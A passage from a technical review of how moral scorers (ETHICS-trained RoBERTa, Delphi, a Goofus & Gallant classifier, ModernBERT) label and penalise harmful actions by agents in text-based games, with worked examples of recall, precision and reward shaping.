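Defenders of the labels can reply that the workers were answering a different question. A pro tanto label marks one moral consideration rather than judging the whole situation, so a worker who approves of smashing a window to reach someone in danger doesn't contradict the label for property damage. Hendrycks and colleagues do not present their labels as absolute moral judgements. They invite others to relabel the marked scenarios under different moral frameworks and strongly discourage using the existing labels in deployed systems.

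This reply is somewhat persuasive about the mismatches on valence, though workers who saw both good and bad effects could tick both "good for others" and "bad for others". It is much less persuasive about the rest of the label. Whether an action affects the player or somebody else doesn't depend on whether it was justified, yet requiring a match on target lowered the rate by 17 points, and requiring a match on degree lowered it by another 26.

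The reply also limits what a violation score can mean. If no single label is a verdict in context, then neither is the total.

### Scoring agents with noisy labels

Ammanabrolu and colleagues responded to their own findings by dropping target and degree. In their main results, a harmful action counts once, however serious it is and whomever it hurts. They also published results under the original scoring. The table compares the two for five agents, including GALAD, their own agent, which learns to propose fewer harmful candidate actions:

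| Agent | Valence only | Original scoring | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIL | 2.74 | 3.62 | 1.32 |
| CALM | 2.35 | 3.17 | 1.35 |
| CALM steered by a scorer | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| The same, with more data for proposing actions | 2.16 | 2.85 | 1.32 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 |

The agents rank in the same order under both methods, and in each case GALAD does about 25% less harm per point of progress than the next-best agent.

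This is reassuring about the ranking, but it is a fairly weak test of the labels. The ratio between the two measures hardly varies across these agents, so switching measures mostly rescaled their scores. Agents that differed more in the seriousness of their harms could rank differently under each measure. Both measures also depend on the valence labels, so an error in those labels would affect both measures equally.

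The order of the agents does change in some individual games. In *Zork II*, the steered CALM agent does less harm than GALAD when only valence counts (1.24 against 1.60) but more under the original scoring (2.27 against 2.03). The two agents also swap places in *Seastalker* and *Suspect*. Averages over all 25 games are therefore more reliable than a result from one game.

Users of MACHIAVELLI, the menu-based benchmark, face the same problem when they train scorers on its labels. Mujtaba and colleagues judge their agents against the combined labels of experts. For training, they discard examples on which crowd workers did not reach a consensus. That removes noise, but the scorer then learns nothing from contested cases, which an agent will still encounter.

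### Language models as annotators

Labelling by hand is slow, and language models might be able to do it instead. Recent studies have compared models with human annotators on other kinds of text, with encouraging results for simple judgements.

Skorski and Landowska tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages that nearly 700 people had labelled for moral themes such as care and fairness. Those people often disagreed, so the researchers had no definitive labels to test against. They used a statistical model to estimate each text's most likely true label and each annotator's error rates, treating the language model as one more annotator.

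The language models typically ranked in the top quarter. On average, they missed 19.4% of the moral content, while people missed 52.7%. They also wrongly flagged 16.1% of the texts that had no moral content, compared with 10.1% for people. If people reading game code miss nearly as much, the main fault of the reference labels is missing entries, which neither agreement study looked for. However, spotting a theft in source code is a different task from spotting an appeal to fairness in a tweet, and the Infocom team may have been far more thorough.

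Models come close to people on plain verdicts. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of the human annotators 88% to 89% of the time. Pairs of people agreed 88% of the time, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a majority is easier to match than an individual. With three annotators and two possible answers, 88% pairwise agreement implies that each person matched the majority about 94% of the time on average, partly because their own vote counted toward it.

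The models did less well at giving the same reasons as people. In one scenario, someone who is supposed to pay at a toll booth gives the excuse "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. This matters for a benchmark like MACHIAVELLI, where an annotator has to name the type of violation. People don't agree much on reasons either. When people and models chose the moral principles behind a judgement of wrongdoing, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, on a scale where 1 means identical choices.

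A model's consistency is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *The Moralization Corpus*, the models that performed worst gave the most consistent answers across different prompts. Combining several different models is a better safeguard. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) takes the median rating of five models, and outside human raters broadly agreed with that median on 20 deliberately difficult stories. The raters also found the judgements hard where agreement was weakest.

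A median gives one answer per scene and hides how many people would reject it. Language models are also unreliable at estimating such disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared model ratings with two international surveys and found that the models underestimated how much countries disagree, especially about sexuality and the family. Two of them ranked homosexuality among the topics with the most agreement. Recording moral disagreement in the labels therefore still requires asking people from the groups concerned.

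## Training a scorer and testing it on game text

Researchers make a scorer by further training a general language model on descriptions of conduct that people have judged. In the simplest case, the model outputs a probability p that the conduct is wrong. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for conduct that people judged wrong and −log(1 − p) for conduct they accepted. For a burglary that people judged wrong, the penalty is 1.61 if the model outputs 0.2 and 0.11 if it outputs 0.9.

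Scorers for text-based games differ mainly in whose judgements they learned from and in how much of the game they read.

### Whose judgements the scorers learned

The smallest collection of examples comes from the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced both boys' names with pronouns. They labelled everything Gallant does "normative", meaning in line with social norms, and everything Goofus does "non-normative". Nobody had to judge each sentence separately, because the strip consistently shows Gallant behaving well and Goofus behaving badly. The resulting classifier gives a sentence two scores, one for each label.

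*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much larger collection, ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples in five parts. The commonsense-morality part trains a model to recognise when a first-person narrator has done something they clearly shouldn't have. Crowd workers wrote about 10,000 short scenarios for it, in pairs with one wrong and one acceptable action. Another 11,000 or so are long posts from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, and avoided dilemmas. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason. This is close to the pro tanto standard of the Infocom labels, so ETHICS is a sensible source of training data for a scorer in those games.

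The utilitarian part of ETHICS instead trains a model to give each scenario a number U for how pleasant it would be for the person in it. Crowd workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by pleasantness. If people preferred s₁ to s₂, the training penalty is −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is 0.69 if the model rates the two scenarios equally and 0.05 if it rates the preferred one 3 points higher. Because the penalty depends only on differences in U, zero has no special meaning on this scale, and training doesn't set how low U must be before an action counts as wrong.

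Delphi has by far the most training examples. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it to predict what people would say, using 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. According to Ammanabrolu and colleagues, the judgements come from five existing datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS, so Delphi may make some of the same mistakes as scorers trained on ETHICS alone. Delphi can take account of circumstances mentioned in a short description. For example, it rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

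None of these collections contains text from the games where the scorers were later used. Mujtaba and colleagues instead trained on labelled choices from the training games of MACHIAVELLI, the menu-based benchmark. They fine-tuned a separate copy of ModernBERT, a fast text classifier from 2024, for each type of violation, such as killing or deception.

| Scorer | Training examples | What it reads in a game | Output |
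|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* classifier | 1,387 comic-strip sentences | A crowd worker's description of the action | Two scores, normative and non-normative |
| RoBERTa, commonsense | About 14,000 scenarios from ETHICS | "I" plus the command | Probability that the action is wrong |
| RoBERTa, utilitarian | Ranked pairs of scenarios from ETHICS | "I" plus the command | Pleasantness, on an open scale |
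| Delphi | 1.7 million everyday judgements | The last two game texts and the action | Probabilities of good, neutral and bad |
| ModernBERT classifiers | Labelled choices from other games | The scene and the choice | Probability of one type of violation |

All these scorers inherit the outlook of a fairly narrow group. The comic reflects American norms, and the ETHICS writers came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When Indian annotators judged the commonsense test examples, they matched the labels 93.9% of the time. This suggests wide agreement on clear-cut cases, but the researchers had already discarded the examples their own annotators disagreed on.

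### The argument over Delphi

Jiang and colleagues put Delphi online, where the public sent it more than four million queries. Its answers were often sensible but, as the researchers acknowledge, sometimes biased. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) criticize Delphi for giving verdicts without naming the principles behind them. They also object that much of its training data came originally from forums such as Reddit, so it may have learned from biased or inappropriate examples. They recommend children's stories instead, because these are written to teach social norms.

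The first criticism applies to nearly every scorer in the table, including the comic classifier. To address it, Al Nahian and colleagues propose labeling each comic panel with the principle it illustrates, chosen from a list of 27. But crowd workers agreed only moderately about which principle applied (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54), and a classifier trained on later labels picked the main principle 53% of the time. The criticism of Reddit is harder to dismiss, because requiring 95% agreement, as ETHICS does, removes disputes that divide the forum's users but not opinions that they share and other people reject.

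Jiang and colleagues had answered objections of this kind in their own paper. They call Delphi a descriptive model, meaning that it predicts people's moral judgements but does not establish that they are correct. They borrow a framework from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed developing ethics by collecting people's considered judgements and then correcting them with principles of justice. Delphi attempts only the first step. They also argue that leaving moral judgement out of AI systems is no safer, since those systems already make decisions with moral consequences.

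The descriptive defence is reasonable for a research demonstration, but it is weaker when a designer uses Delphi to steer an agent. A prediction that most people would disapprove of an action then becomes a rule against it, even though the prediction has not been corrected by principles. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues published an account of the project in *Nature Machine Intelligence* under a more cautious title, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Mujtaba and colleagues cite it as showing that AI models can recognise moral judgements, which is a more modest claim than saying that the models judge well.

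### What the scorer gets to read

For the Infocom games, Hendrycks and colleagues put "I" before the command and a full stop after it, then pass that sentence to RoBERTa. The format resembles the short first-person scenarios in ETHICS. It also saves computation, because a scorer that reads only the command can rate "open case" once and reuse the score whenever the command recurs.

The drawback is that the scorer's input includes neither the scene nor the consequences of the action. "I eat cake." does not mention that the icing reads "Explode". Taking a lamp gets the same score whether the lamp belongs to the player or to someone else. No amount of extra training on ETHICS would fix these cases, because the input lacks the relevant facts.

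Delphi, as Ammanabrolu and colleagues use it, reads the last two pieces of game text along with the action. The ModernBERT classifiers read the scene and the proposed choice, up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Both can therefore distinguish one person's lamp from another's if the text mentions the owner. But they still have to predict an action's consequences when they rate a list of candidates, because only a scorer that runs after the action can read the game's reply.

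Giving a classifier more text doesn't always make it more accurate. Al Nahian and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiments on naming the principle behind a comic panel. A classifier that read a description of the whole scene as well as the action picked the main principle 52.3% of the time, against 52.9% for one that read the action alone. The researchers suspect that the longer text made the relevant details harder to pick out. This is weak evidence against giving game scorers more context, because the classifier had little chance to learn which details mattered from 655 training examples, and naming a principle is a different task from spotting a theft. It does suggest that a scorer trained on single sentences may handle a long scene badly.

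### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text

Scorers do well on new examples of the kind they trained on. The best classifier trained on the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* was based on the language model BERT and matched the labels on 90.8% of held-out sentences from the strip. RoBERTa scored 90.4% on the ordinary ETHICS commonsense test, and Delphi scored 92.8% on held-out judgements from its own collection.

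These figures partly reflect how well the models learned the habits of their sources. When Frazier and colleagues asked 20 people to classify sentences from the comic, the people matched the strip's labels only 81.8% of the time. A classifier that beats people by 9 points has probably learned something about how the strip's writers describe Goofus, as well as what counts as bad behaviour. But it was detecting more than cheerful or gloomy language. In 2025 Al Nahian and colleagues reported 94.1% for a newer version, while an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier scored 62.5% on the same test. The newer result may be fragile, because similar models reached only about 73% on the smaller set of panels that came with pictures.

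ETHICS also has a hard test, on which RoBERTa scored 63.4%; guessing would give 50%. *Ethic-BERT* (2025) reports that the test's creators trained two small models, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, and kept the examples on which these made the largest errors. DistilRoBERTa is a compressed version of RoBERTa, so the test contains the sort of examples that RoBERTa is likely to get wrong. The 63.4% shows that RoBERTa's moral knowledge has large gaps, but it is not an estimate of how often the scorer will be right about a game command.

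Frazier and colleagues tested the comic classifier, without further training, on two unfamiliar sources: *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and a set of science fiction plot summaries. The best accuracy was 74.1% on *Plotto* and 73.1% on the science fiction. The *Plotto* result is less impressive than it looks, because the published precision and recall imply that about three quarters of the sentences have the same label. A program that always chose the more common label would also have scored about 74% on *Plotto*, but only about 62% on the science fiction.

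The two results also came from different classifiers. The one based on BERT did best on *Plotto* but got 65.0% on science fiction, while one based on another model, XLNet, did best on science fiction but got 54.3% on *Plotto*. Training on some labelled examples from each new source raised the best scores to 83.8% and 87.4%. In their 2021 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues report that the classifier scored 83% and 85% on two unfamiliar sources without extra training, well above the 2019 scores without extra training.

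Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other, so the test on the Infocom games used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a scorer rates a randomly chosen harmful action as worse than a randomly chosen harmless one, and a scorer that guesses at random gets 50%. For example, if two harmful actions score 0.7 and 0.3 for wrongness and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful action scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

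Hendrycks and colleagues followed the expert walkthroughs and had the CALM language model propose 100 commands at each step. They then compared the scorers' ratings with the reference labels for which commands were immoral. The commonsense scorer had an AUROC of 72.5% and the utilitarian scorer 59.4%. Given one immoral command and one harmless command, the commonsense scorer rated the harmless one as worse in more than a quarter of pairs, and the utilitarian scorer did so in about 40%.

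The utilitarian scorer did poorly partly because its training examples rank scenarios by how pleasant they are for the person in them, which in a game is the player. Stealing a jewel may be pleasant for the thief. Violence and death are unpleasant to read about from anyone's perspective, which may explain why an agent steered by this scorer committed fewer of the most serious acts even though it did more harm overall.

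Some of the commonsense scorer's errors occur because it sees the command without the scene, and some come from gaps in its training. Others may be disagreements with the labels, since crowd workers who read an action along with the 15 turns before it often disagreed with its label. The AUROC cannot separate these causes. Giving the same model the scene as well as the command, with suitable training, would show how much the missing context hurts its performance.

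### Rare harms and the flagging threshold

An AUROC summarizes a scorer's performance across all thresholds, but flagging actions requires choosing one threshold, τ. Lowering the threshold on a wrongness score catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones. Hendrycks and colleagues set τ at 0.39 for the commonsense scorer, flagging actions rated above it, and at −1.92 for the utilitarian scorer, flagging actions rated below it. At these thresholds, each scorer flagged 10% of the harmless commands along the walkthroughs. This equal false-alarm rate allowed a fairer comparison of the agents they steered.

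A false-alarm rate of 10% sounds modest, but most commands in a game are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of candidate actions are harmful. Of 1,000 candidates, 30 are harmful and 970 are harmless, and the scorer flags 97 of the harmless ones. How many of the 30 it catches depends on its *recall*, the share of harmful actions that it flags. The recalls in this table are assumptions:

| Assumed recall | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flagged actions that are harmful |
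|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10 | 97 | 9% |
| 60% | 18 | 97 | 16% |
| 90% | 27 | 97 | 22% |
| 100% | 30 | 97 | 24% |

Even a scorer that never missed a harmful action would be wrong about three quarters of the actions it flagged. The last column is the scorer's *precision*. If b is the share of actions that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

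The 33% in the first row is a rough guess at the commonsense scorer's recall. It assumes that the scorer's ratings of harmful and harmless commands follow two bell curves of equal width, in which case an AUROC of 72.5% implies a recall of about 33% at a 10% false-alarm rate. The real ratings may not follow such curves. If they do, the scorer misses about 20 of the 30 harmful actions.

Whether such a scorer is worth using depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful action than to flag a harmless one. In the first row, the scorer catches 10 harmful actions but raises 97 false alarms, so flagging is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about ten times as bad as a false alarm. That is clearly true for murder but perhaps not for rudeness. False alarms also matter less when the agent has good alternatives. With 30 candidates at each step, the scorer would flag about three harmless ones,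 and the agent could usually choose something else, but a false alarm is serious if it falls on the only command that solves a puzzle.

A given threshold may also produce a different false-alarm rate in training than the one Hendrycks and colleagues measured, because they measured it along expert walkthroughs, while an agent in training visits other rooms and tries other actions. They advise anyone whose method needs tuning on the reference labels to use five particular games, including *Zork I* and *Sherlock*, and to report results without such tuning where possible.

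A designer with a new game could test a scorer by labelling a sample of commands by hand. The sample would make it much easier to estimate the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless commands flagged) than the recall (the share of harmful commands caught). Labelling 200 commands would give a false-alarm rate of 10% to within about 4 percentage points either way. But if 3% of commands are harmful, the sample would contain only about six harmful ones, far too few to estimate the recall.

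### High recall with low precision

The ModernBERT classifiers show what rare harms do to a scorer in practice. Mujtaba and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.8% and an average recall of 89.6% on games that the classifiers had not trained on. The average F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was only 24.4%. The precision in this table follows from the published recall and F1:

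| Violation | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95.1% | 96.3% | 61.3% | 45% |
| Deception | 90.6% | 85.3% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Killing | 92.5% | 94.2% | 20.3% | 11% |
| Stealing | 91.6% | 97.6% | 11.7% | 6% |
| Unfairness | 67.0% | 66.7% | 2.6% | 1% |

The stealing classifier catches nearly every theft, but about 15 of every 16 choices it flags are not thefts. Its figures imply that well under 1% of choices involve stealing, so a useless program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy above 99%.

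The training method explains part of this. Because violations are rare, Mujtaba and colleagues trained each classifier on equal numbers of choices with and without the violation. A classifier trained that way estimates probabilities as if half of all choices were violations. Multiplying the odds it gives by b / (1 − b), where b is the real share of violations, corrects for this. For example, an output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of choices are violations, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

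Mujtaba and colleagues accept the low precision because they consider a miss riskier than a false alarm. To balance the two better, they suggest adjusting the thresholds or weighting some errors more heavily in training. The low precision affects their agent less than the F1 score suggests, because the agent compares the choices within a scene, and overstating the risk of every choice equally does not change their order. It would have its full effect if a designer used the same classifiers to ban any choice scored above 50%.

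High recall is also easier to achieve here than it would be for a scorer trained on comics. The test games were new to the classifiers, but their labels follow the same definitions as the training labels, and the games share a menu format. The results provide little evidence of how well the classifiers would perform on terse typed commands such as "get glasses".

### Sensitivity to wording

A scorer rates a description of an action, and the same action can be described in many ways. In the 2021 experiments by Al Nahian and colleagues, the comic classifier classified crowd workers' descriptions of the game commands. One worker described "eat carrot" as "He ate the carrot but it was gross," which added a complaint to a harmless action.

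These are the classifier's average confidences for some of the commands, over the workers' descriptions:

| Command | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Take money | 0.360 | 0.205 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Of the 36 commands that the researchers list, only five lean "non-normative" on average. These are walking in each of the four compass directions and beating the informant. The classifier leans towards "normative" for annoying one's teammates.

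The descriptions may be part of the problem. Al Nahian and colleagues note that workers sometimes added loaded words to neutral commands such as "go" and "look", but left them out where a reader might expect them, as in "shoot robbers". The comic also contains few scenes of people walking around post offices or interrogating informants, so the classifier had few such examples to learn from. A designer can't easily separate these two causes, which have the same effect on the agent.

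To test whether wording changes behaviour, the researchers trained the same type of agent in Superhero World with three sets of descriptions. The game, the available actions and the points stayed the same. With two of the sets, the agent learned to strongly prefer the peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier misclassified some actions, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent ones. This shows that paraphrasing alone can change what an agent learns, but not how often wording matters, since the experiment covers only one small game and one way of combining the classifier's scores with the reward.

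The scorers trained on ETHICS have similar weaknesses. The utilitarian model that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues examined gave "My cup is half full" a pleasantness score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7. It rated winning $100,000 slightly above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. A model's uncertainty also does not reliably identify contested cases. When the researchers used it to tell divisive scenarios from clear-cut ones, RoBERTa's AUROC was 69%, and two other models did worse.

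Averaging a scorer's ratings over several descriptions of each action would reduce the effect of a phrase that the scorer happens to misjudge. It would not help if the scorer misjudges every natural description of the action, and it multiplies the number of ratings needed.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can act as a scorer without further training. The designer writes a prompt containing the scene, the action and a question about the action, and the model replies with a verdict or a number. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) tried this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and found that it performed much better than earlier models. Its performance improved significantly when the prompt explained the context of the moral judgements and included similar examples from the training set. They concluded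 that working with common human values is not the hard problem for AI ethics.

Later evidence supports learned scorers for clear-cut cases. The 2025 models that Machidon and colleagues tested came close to people in judging short moral scenarios. But ETHICS has been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on its examples, and the scenarios in both collections state the relevant facts. A game judge has to gather those facts from pages of earlier text to decide whether "get glasses" is theft.

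Language models also explain judgements well when the task is easy. For the 2025 comic dataset, Al Nahian and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times for the principles behind each panel and kept the most common answers. Human reviewers checked 100 panels and accepted at least one of the model's two principles for 93% of them and both for 61%. The prompt had already told GPT-4o whether the behaviour was good or bad, and the reviewers were approving suggestions instead of choosing principles themselves, so the check did not test moral judgement.

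The question in the prompt matters as much as the model. If the prompt asks whether an action is wrong, a capable model that has read the whole story may answer no for a burglary that saves a life. The Infocom labels are pro tanto, meaning they set aside any justification, so they would still count the burglary, and the model would appear to have missed a violation. To predict those labels, the prompt has to ask whether the action harms anyone or breaks a rule, regardless of the reason for it. A designer who wants good conduct more than a good benchmark score may prefer to ask whether the action is wrong.

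Running such a judge takes a lot of computation, which limits how a designer can use it. An agent that trains for 15,000 steps with 30 candidate actions at each needs up to 450,000 ratings, and storing old ratings saves little when the judge reads a different scene each time. In 2022, Ammanabrolu and colleagues considered it infeasible to run even Delphi, with its 11 billion parameters, at every step. Instead, they used it in advance to train an action-proposing model about a hundredth of its size. A prompted agent that plays for 500 steps and issues one command at a time needs only 500 ratings, which makes a large judge that reads the full scene much more practical.

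## Putting the score into the reward

The simplest way to make a scorer's judgement matter to an agent is to charge the agent for every action the scorer flags. The designer picks a penalty weight w and changes the reward to

r′ = r − w if the scorer rates the action's wrongness above τ, and r′ = r otherwise

The agent then learns from r′ as it would from the game reward r. This is additive reward shaping. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found that a significant number of projects put ethics into the reward, some as an objective alongside the task and some as a penalty for misconduct.

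### When a penalty changes the best action

Suppose a harmful action earns Δ more points than the best harmless alternative, and the scorer flags it with probability p. The penalty costs the agent w × p on average, so the harmless action becomes the better choice only if

w × p > Δ

Hendrycks and colleagues set the penalty weight w to 0.5. Even if the scorer flags every theft, a theft worth 5 points still earns 4.5 after the penalty. Deterring it would take a weight above 5 if the scorer always flags it, and above 15 if the scorer does so a third of the time. If the scorer flags the theft with probability p and the harmless alternative with probability q, deterrence requires w × (p − q) > Δ, where Δ is the number of extra points the theft earns before penalties. With p at 33% and q at 10%, w would have to exceed about 22.

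A scorer that reads only the typed command gives the same command the same score every time, so p is always 0 or 1. If the scorer doesn't flag the wording of a theft, the agent receives no penalty for it, whatever the weight.

In a longer plan, Δ is a difference between Q-values, and the penalties are discounted like the points. In the bank robbery from Superhero World, with γ at 0.9 and 10 points for stopping the robber, the violent route is worth 8.1 at the start and the peaceful one 5.9, before penalties. If the scorer flags the first command (beating the informant) and the third (shooting the robber), the violent route loses w + 0.81w. It still has the higher value unless w is above about 1.2.

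A penalty too small to change the best action can still change behaviour, because the DRRN doesn't always pick the action with the highest Q-value. With w at 0.5, the violent route's value falls to about 7.2, and the agent would choose it 3.6 times as often as the peaceful route, down from nine times.

Results from another kind of game fit the condition. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which harmless animals are easy food. They wrote the violation detector by hand, so scorer error had almost no effect on the results. Killing an animal was worth about 2.5 points to the agent. Without a penalty, the agent killed at least one animal in 95% of episodes. A penalty of 1 point reduced that only to 76%, and a penalty of 10 points to 1%.

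*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states a general version of this: if at least one ethical policy (a rule for choosing actions) exists, some weight makes every reward-maximising policy ethical. The result depends on a signal that detects the violations. If a learned scorer misses a harm, p = 0 and no weight is large enough to penalise it.

Even with a very high w, a designer still has to consider Δ, because the penalty also applies to commands flagged by mistake. With w at 10, the agent avoids any flagged command that gains it less than 10 points, including one that harms nobody and solves a puzzle.

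### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Researchers usually shape rewards for a different purpose, to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Careless shaping can change it anyway. In one well-known case, an agent that earned extra reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles and keep collecting the reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid such failures. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step's reward

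γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting: the additions sum to zero around any loop, so going in circles earns nothing. Ng and his co-authors proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best. They also proved that any other kind of bonus can change it, unless one assumes more about the task.

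An ethical penalty has to avoid this guarantee. Suppose a designer gives a potential of −5 to every state in which the player has stolen something, and 0 to all others, including the end of the game. With γ at 0.9, the theft subtracts 4.5 points from the reward. Each later step then adds 0.5, and the end of the game adds 5. After discounting, these additions total exactly 4.5, which cancels the penalty.

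The Infocom games sometimes award points for harm, so a penalty that left the best policy unchanged would have failed. In practice, the agents of 2021 and 2022 earned less than 4% of the points on average and were far from the best policy, so much of a penalty's effect came from discouraging them from trying certain actions as they learned.

### Penalties in the Infocom games

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the CALM agent with a penalty of 0.5 on each immoral action. They identified immoral actions with their commonsense scorer in one condition and with the reference labels in the other, an oracle condition.

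| Agent | Violation score | Percent completion | Relative violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, no penalty | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Penalty from the scorer | 2.15 | 3.68 | 0.58 |
| Penalty from the reference labels (oracle) | 1.26 | 3.64 | 0.35 |

The scorer's penalty reduced the violation score by 31% without reducing progress. This was about half the reduction achieved with perfect labels at the same weight. Violations fell in 22 of the 25 games and rose in *Cutthroats*, *Trinity* and *Zork II*.

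*Starcross* and *Moonmist* account for well over half of the total reduction. The violation score fell from 10.76 to 1.37 in *Starcross*, where the agent made no progress, and from 9.31 to 4.26 in *Moonmist*. Without *Starcross*, the average reduction is 22%. The value of a better scorer also varies by game. In *Deadline*, the violation score was 4.10 with the scorer's penalty and 1.12 with the oracle's, but in *Suspect* the two were almost equal, at 3.62 and 3.55.

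The 1.26 that remains under the oracle cannot come from scorer errors. Some of it probably comes from the small penalty weight. Under the DRRN's action-selection rule, lowering an action's Q-value by 0.5 makes the agent choose it about 61% as often relative to the alternatives, which is a fairly weak deterrent. The penalty also ignored severity, so a murder was penalized no more than a rude remark.

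Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that reward shaping works less well than policy shaping, in which the same labels brought the violation score down to 0.13. But they used a weight of 10 for policy shaping, 20 times the weight they used in the reward, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the weight.

### A heavier penalty that backfired

Ammanabrolu and colleagues tried reward shaping on GALAD, their agent that already favours harmless actions when proposing candidates. At each step, they used a smaller version of Delphi to rate how unacceptable the action was and subtracted 10 times that rating from the reward. They also trained a reversed version of GALAD to propose unacceptable actions.

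| Agent | Harm, valence only | Harm, original scoring | Percent completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALAD | 1.26 | 1.66 | 3.76 |
| GALAD with reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.02 | 2.45 |
| Reversed GALAD | 2.20 | 2.93 | 3.49 |

The penalty reduced completion by about a third and increased harm by about a fifth. Per point of progress, the penalised agent did as much harm as the agent that had learned to propose bad actions (0.63 for each, counting valence only). The averages come from five runs of each experiment, and the overall scores varied little between runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the results.

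Ammanabrolu and colleagues blame the difficulty of optimising two goals at once, which they say adds noise to training. A more specific explanation may be the size and form of the penalty. If the weight of 10 multiplies Delphi's probability directly, an action with a 5% probability of being bad incurs a penalty of 0.5 points, the same as a flagged murder did for Hendrycks and colleagues' agent. With γ at 0.9, a 0.5-point penalty on every step adds up to a discounted total of 5 points, which is as large as many of the rewards for solving puzzles. The agent might then learn to avoid the penalty instead of playing the game. GALAD's candidate list had also excluded many harmful actions, so a larger share of what the scorer penalised would have been harmless. Nobody has tested these explanations, for example by repeating the experiment with a threshold or a smaller weight.

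The results also varied widely between games, with harm rising in 15 and falling in 10. In *Zork I* it rose from 1.02 to 3.76 while completion fell from 5.22% to 1.89%. In *Trinity* the penalised agent did less harm and got more than three times as far.

These are the main tests on the Infocom games of adding a learned scorer's penalty to the reward, and their results conflict. They show that a penalty can help or hurt, but they differ in the base agent, the scorer, the penalty's weight and the use of a threshold, so they don't show which difference was responsible. Work on MACHIAVELLI doesn't resolve the conflict, because the "artificial conscience" agent that Mujtaba and colleagues compare with their own is trained with a penalty that lowers its Q-values, not its reward.

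Additive rewards are still used with newer scorers. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Their reward is the game payoff plus 0.5 times a score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rates the moral reasoning behind each move from 0 to 4. The researchers had not checked these ratings against human moral judgements.

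### Multiplying instead of adding

Adding a score to the game reward requires choosing w, and the two quantities may have very different scales. Al Nahian and colleagues tried to combine them by multiplication. Their *Goofus & Gallant* classifier produces two raw scores for an action, L₊ for "normative" and L₋ for "non-normative", and each can be any positive or negative number. They trained two agents on different products:

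- GG-pos: r′ = r × L₊
- GG-mix: r′ = r × (L₊ − L₋)

Multiplication works as intended when an action earns points, but not otherwise. This table applies the GG-mix formula to some invented actions:

| Action | Game reward | L₊ − L₋ | Reward the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades the robber to surrender | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Shoots the robber | 10 | −2 | −20 |
| Insults a bystander | 0 | −2 | 0 |
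| Helps a bystander | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attacks a guard and dies | −10 | −2 | 20 |
| Dies saving a child | −10 | 2 | −20 |

Most actions earn no points, so they get no ethical signal of their own, however good or bad they are. When the game reward is negative, the ethical signal has the wrong sign, so a cruel action gets a positive reward and a kind one gets a larger penalty. GG-pos has the same flaws whenever L₊ is negative or r is zero.

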